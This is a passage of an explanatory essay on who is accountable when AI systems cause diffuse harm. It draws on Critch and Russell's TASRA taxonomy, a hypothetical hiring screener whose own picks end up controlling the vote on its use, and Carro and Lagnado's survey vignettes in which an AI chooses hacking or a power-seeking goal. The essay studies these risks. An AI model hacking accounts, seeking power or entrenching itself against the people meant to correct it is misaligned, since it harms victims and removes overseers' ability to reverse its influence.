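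Readers of the post disagreed about how important such processes are. One reviewer considered it among the most important posts on AI risk because it shows that a disaster doesn't require an agent to take over. Another replied that most of the danger does come from agents, so the post draws attention to the wrong problem. The first reviewer also thought that Critch assumes too much efficiency, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. This criticism applies to hiring too, since a firm with loyal staff and few vacancies could keep its human recruiters for years without losing much business.

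### Who should be accountable

The alternative is to name the people who can change the outcome and hold them responsible for it. If the operators' goals explain most of the growth, this is also the most direct remedy. The vendor can change what the model learns from, and the firms can change who votes, without a theory of emergent goals.

Critch later worked on this question with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their paper *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In five of its six types, an identifiable group created the technology, and the types differ in what that group expected or intended. In the remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", no single group is mainly responsible. The paper's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the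 US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

They also describe a fictional case in which employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the arrests make the predictions look correct. An employer that stopped using the algorithm would help its own applicants but wouldn't end the cycle.

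Critch and Russell still call for better regulation, in effect to create an accountable party where there wasn't one. They compare algorithms to food. A shopper can't notice a trace of lead in one meal, even though many such meals cause harm, so a public body sets limits and requires records.

The same reasoning applies to the screener, because a single firm might not be able to see the trend. At a firm that makes 200 hires a year, the screener's decisions would go from 40 to about 46, a change that chance could easily produce. Across 50 such firms, they would go from 2,000 to 2,320, which chance would almost never produce. It would be unfair to blame one firm's hiring director for missing this, but the vendor has the combined figures, and contracts could require it to report them.

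Naming operators therefore works better than general warnings about the process if the operators can see the trend and can stop it. A vendor can cap its own product's share but can't stop firms from switching to a competitor, so limiting the influence of screening software as a whole would take an industry agreement or a regulator. Critch regards the two kinds of remedy as complementary.

### The costs of attributing too much or too little

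If people wrongly conclude that the loop wants influence, they may blame it for decisions that people made. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some evidence about this. Participants in the UK and US read short stories in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, and rated each one's causal role from 0 to 100.

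When the user asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose hacking as the method, participants in the first study gave the AI an average rating of 80 and the user 42. In a second study, when the user specifically told the AI to hack the accounts, the user got 82 and the AI 62. Ratings didn't differ significantly between an AI that chose only the method and one that also chose its own goal of gaining power. These results don't show that people blame AI too readily, because a user who never asked for hacking is arguably less responsible for it.

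Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments is more worrying because the user's behavior stayed the same while the description of the AI changed. They split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25 and the blame rating from 50 to 28. If this carries over to hiring, a report that divides the screener's loop into a model, a retraining process and a market of versions could make the firms that use the screener seem less responsible, even if every detail is accurate.

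When the story included a developer that had released the AI without proper safety testing, or had ignored the test results, participants gave the developer a large causal role. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but barely affected their ratings of the AI. The risk of an undeserved excuse may therefore be greater for the firms that use a screener than for its vendor. This evidence is indirect, because the stories were about an AI that committed a crime, not a slow trend in hiring. Carro and Lagnado also caution that what people report in a survey may differ from how they act.

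Attributing too much also misdirects audits. An auditor who believes that the screener wants influence will look for a hidden plan in the model. The original example has no such plan, so the auditor might clear the product without asking who votes on it. An auditor who expects only growth would start with the voting rule and find the cause much sooner.

The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing needs monitoring because nobody intends the trend and each firm's figures look normal. The firms might also accept that the votes cause growth, close that route, and stop measuring a few years before version D becomes common.

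Searching for a plan that doesn't exist wastes money, but the firms can stop the search at any time. Missing a real trend can be harder to correct, because the screener helps choose the people who would have to correct it. Once C has picked eight of a firm's ten managers, seven managers can be expected to vote in its favor, and six votes are enough. A director who notices the problem only then and puts it to the usual vote will probably lose.
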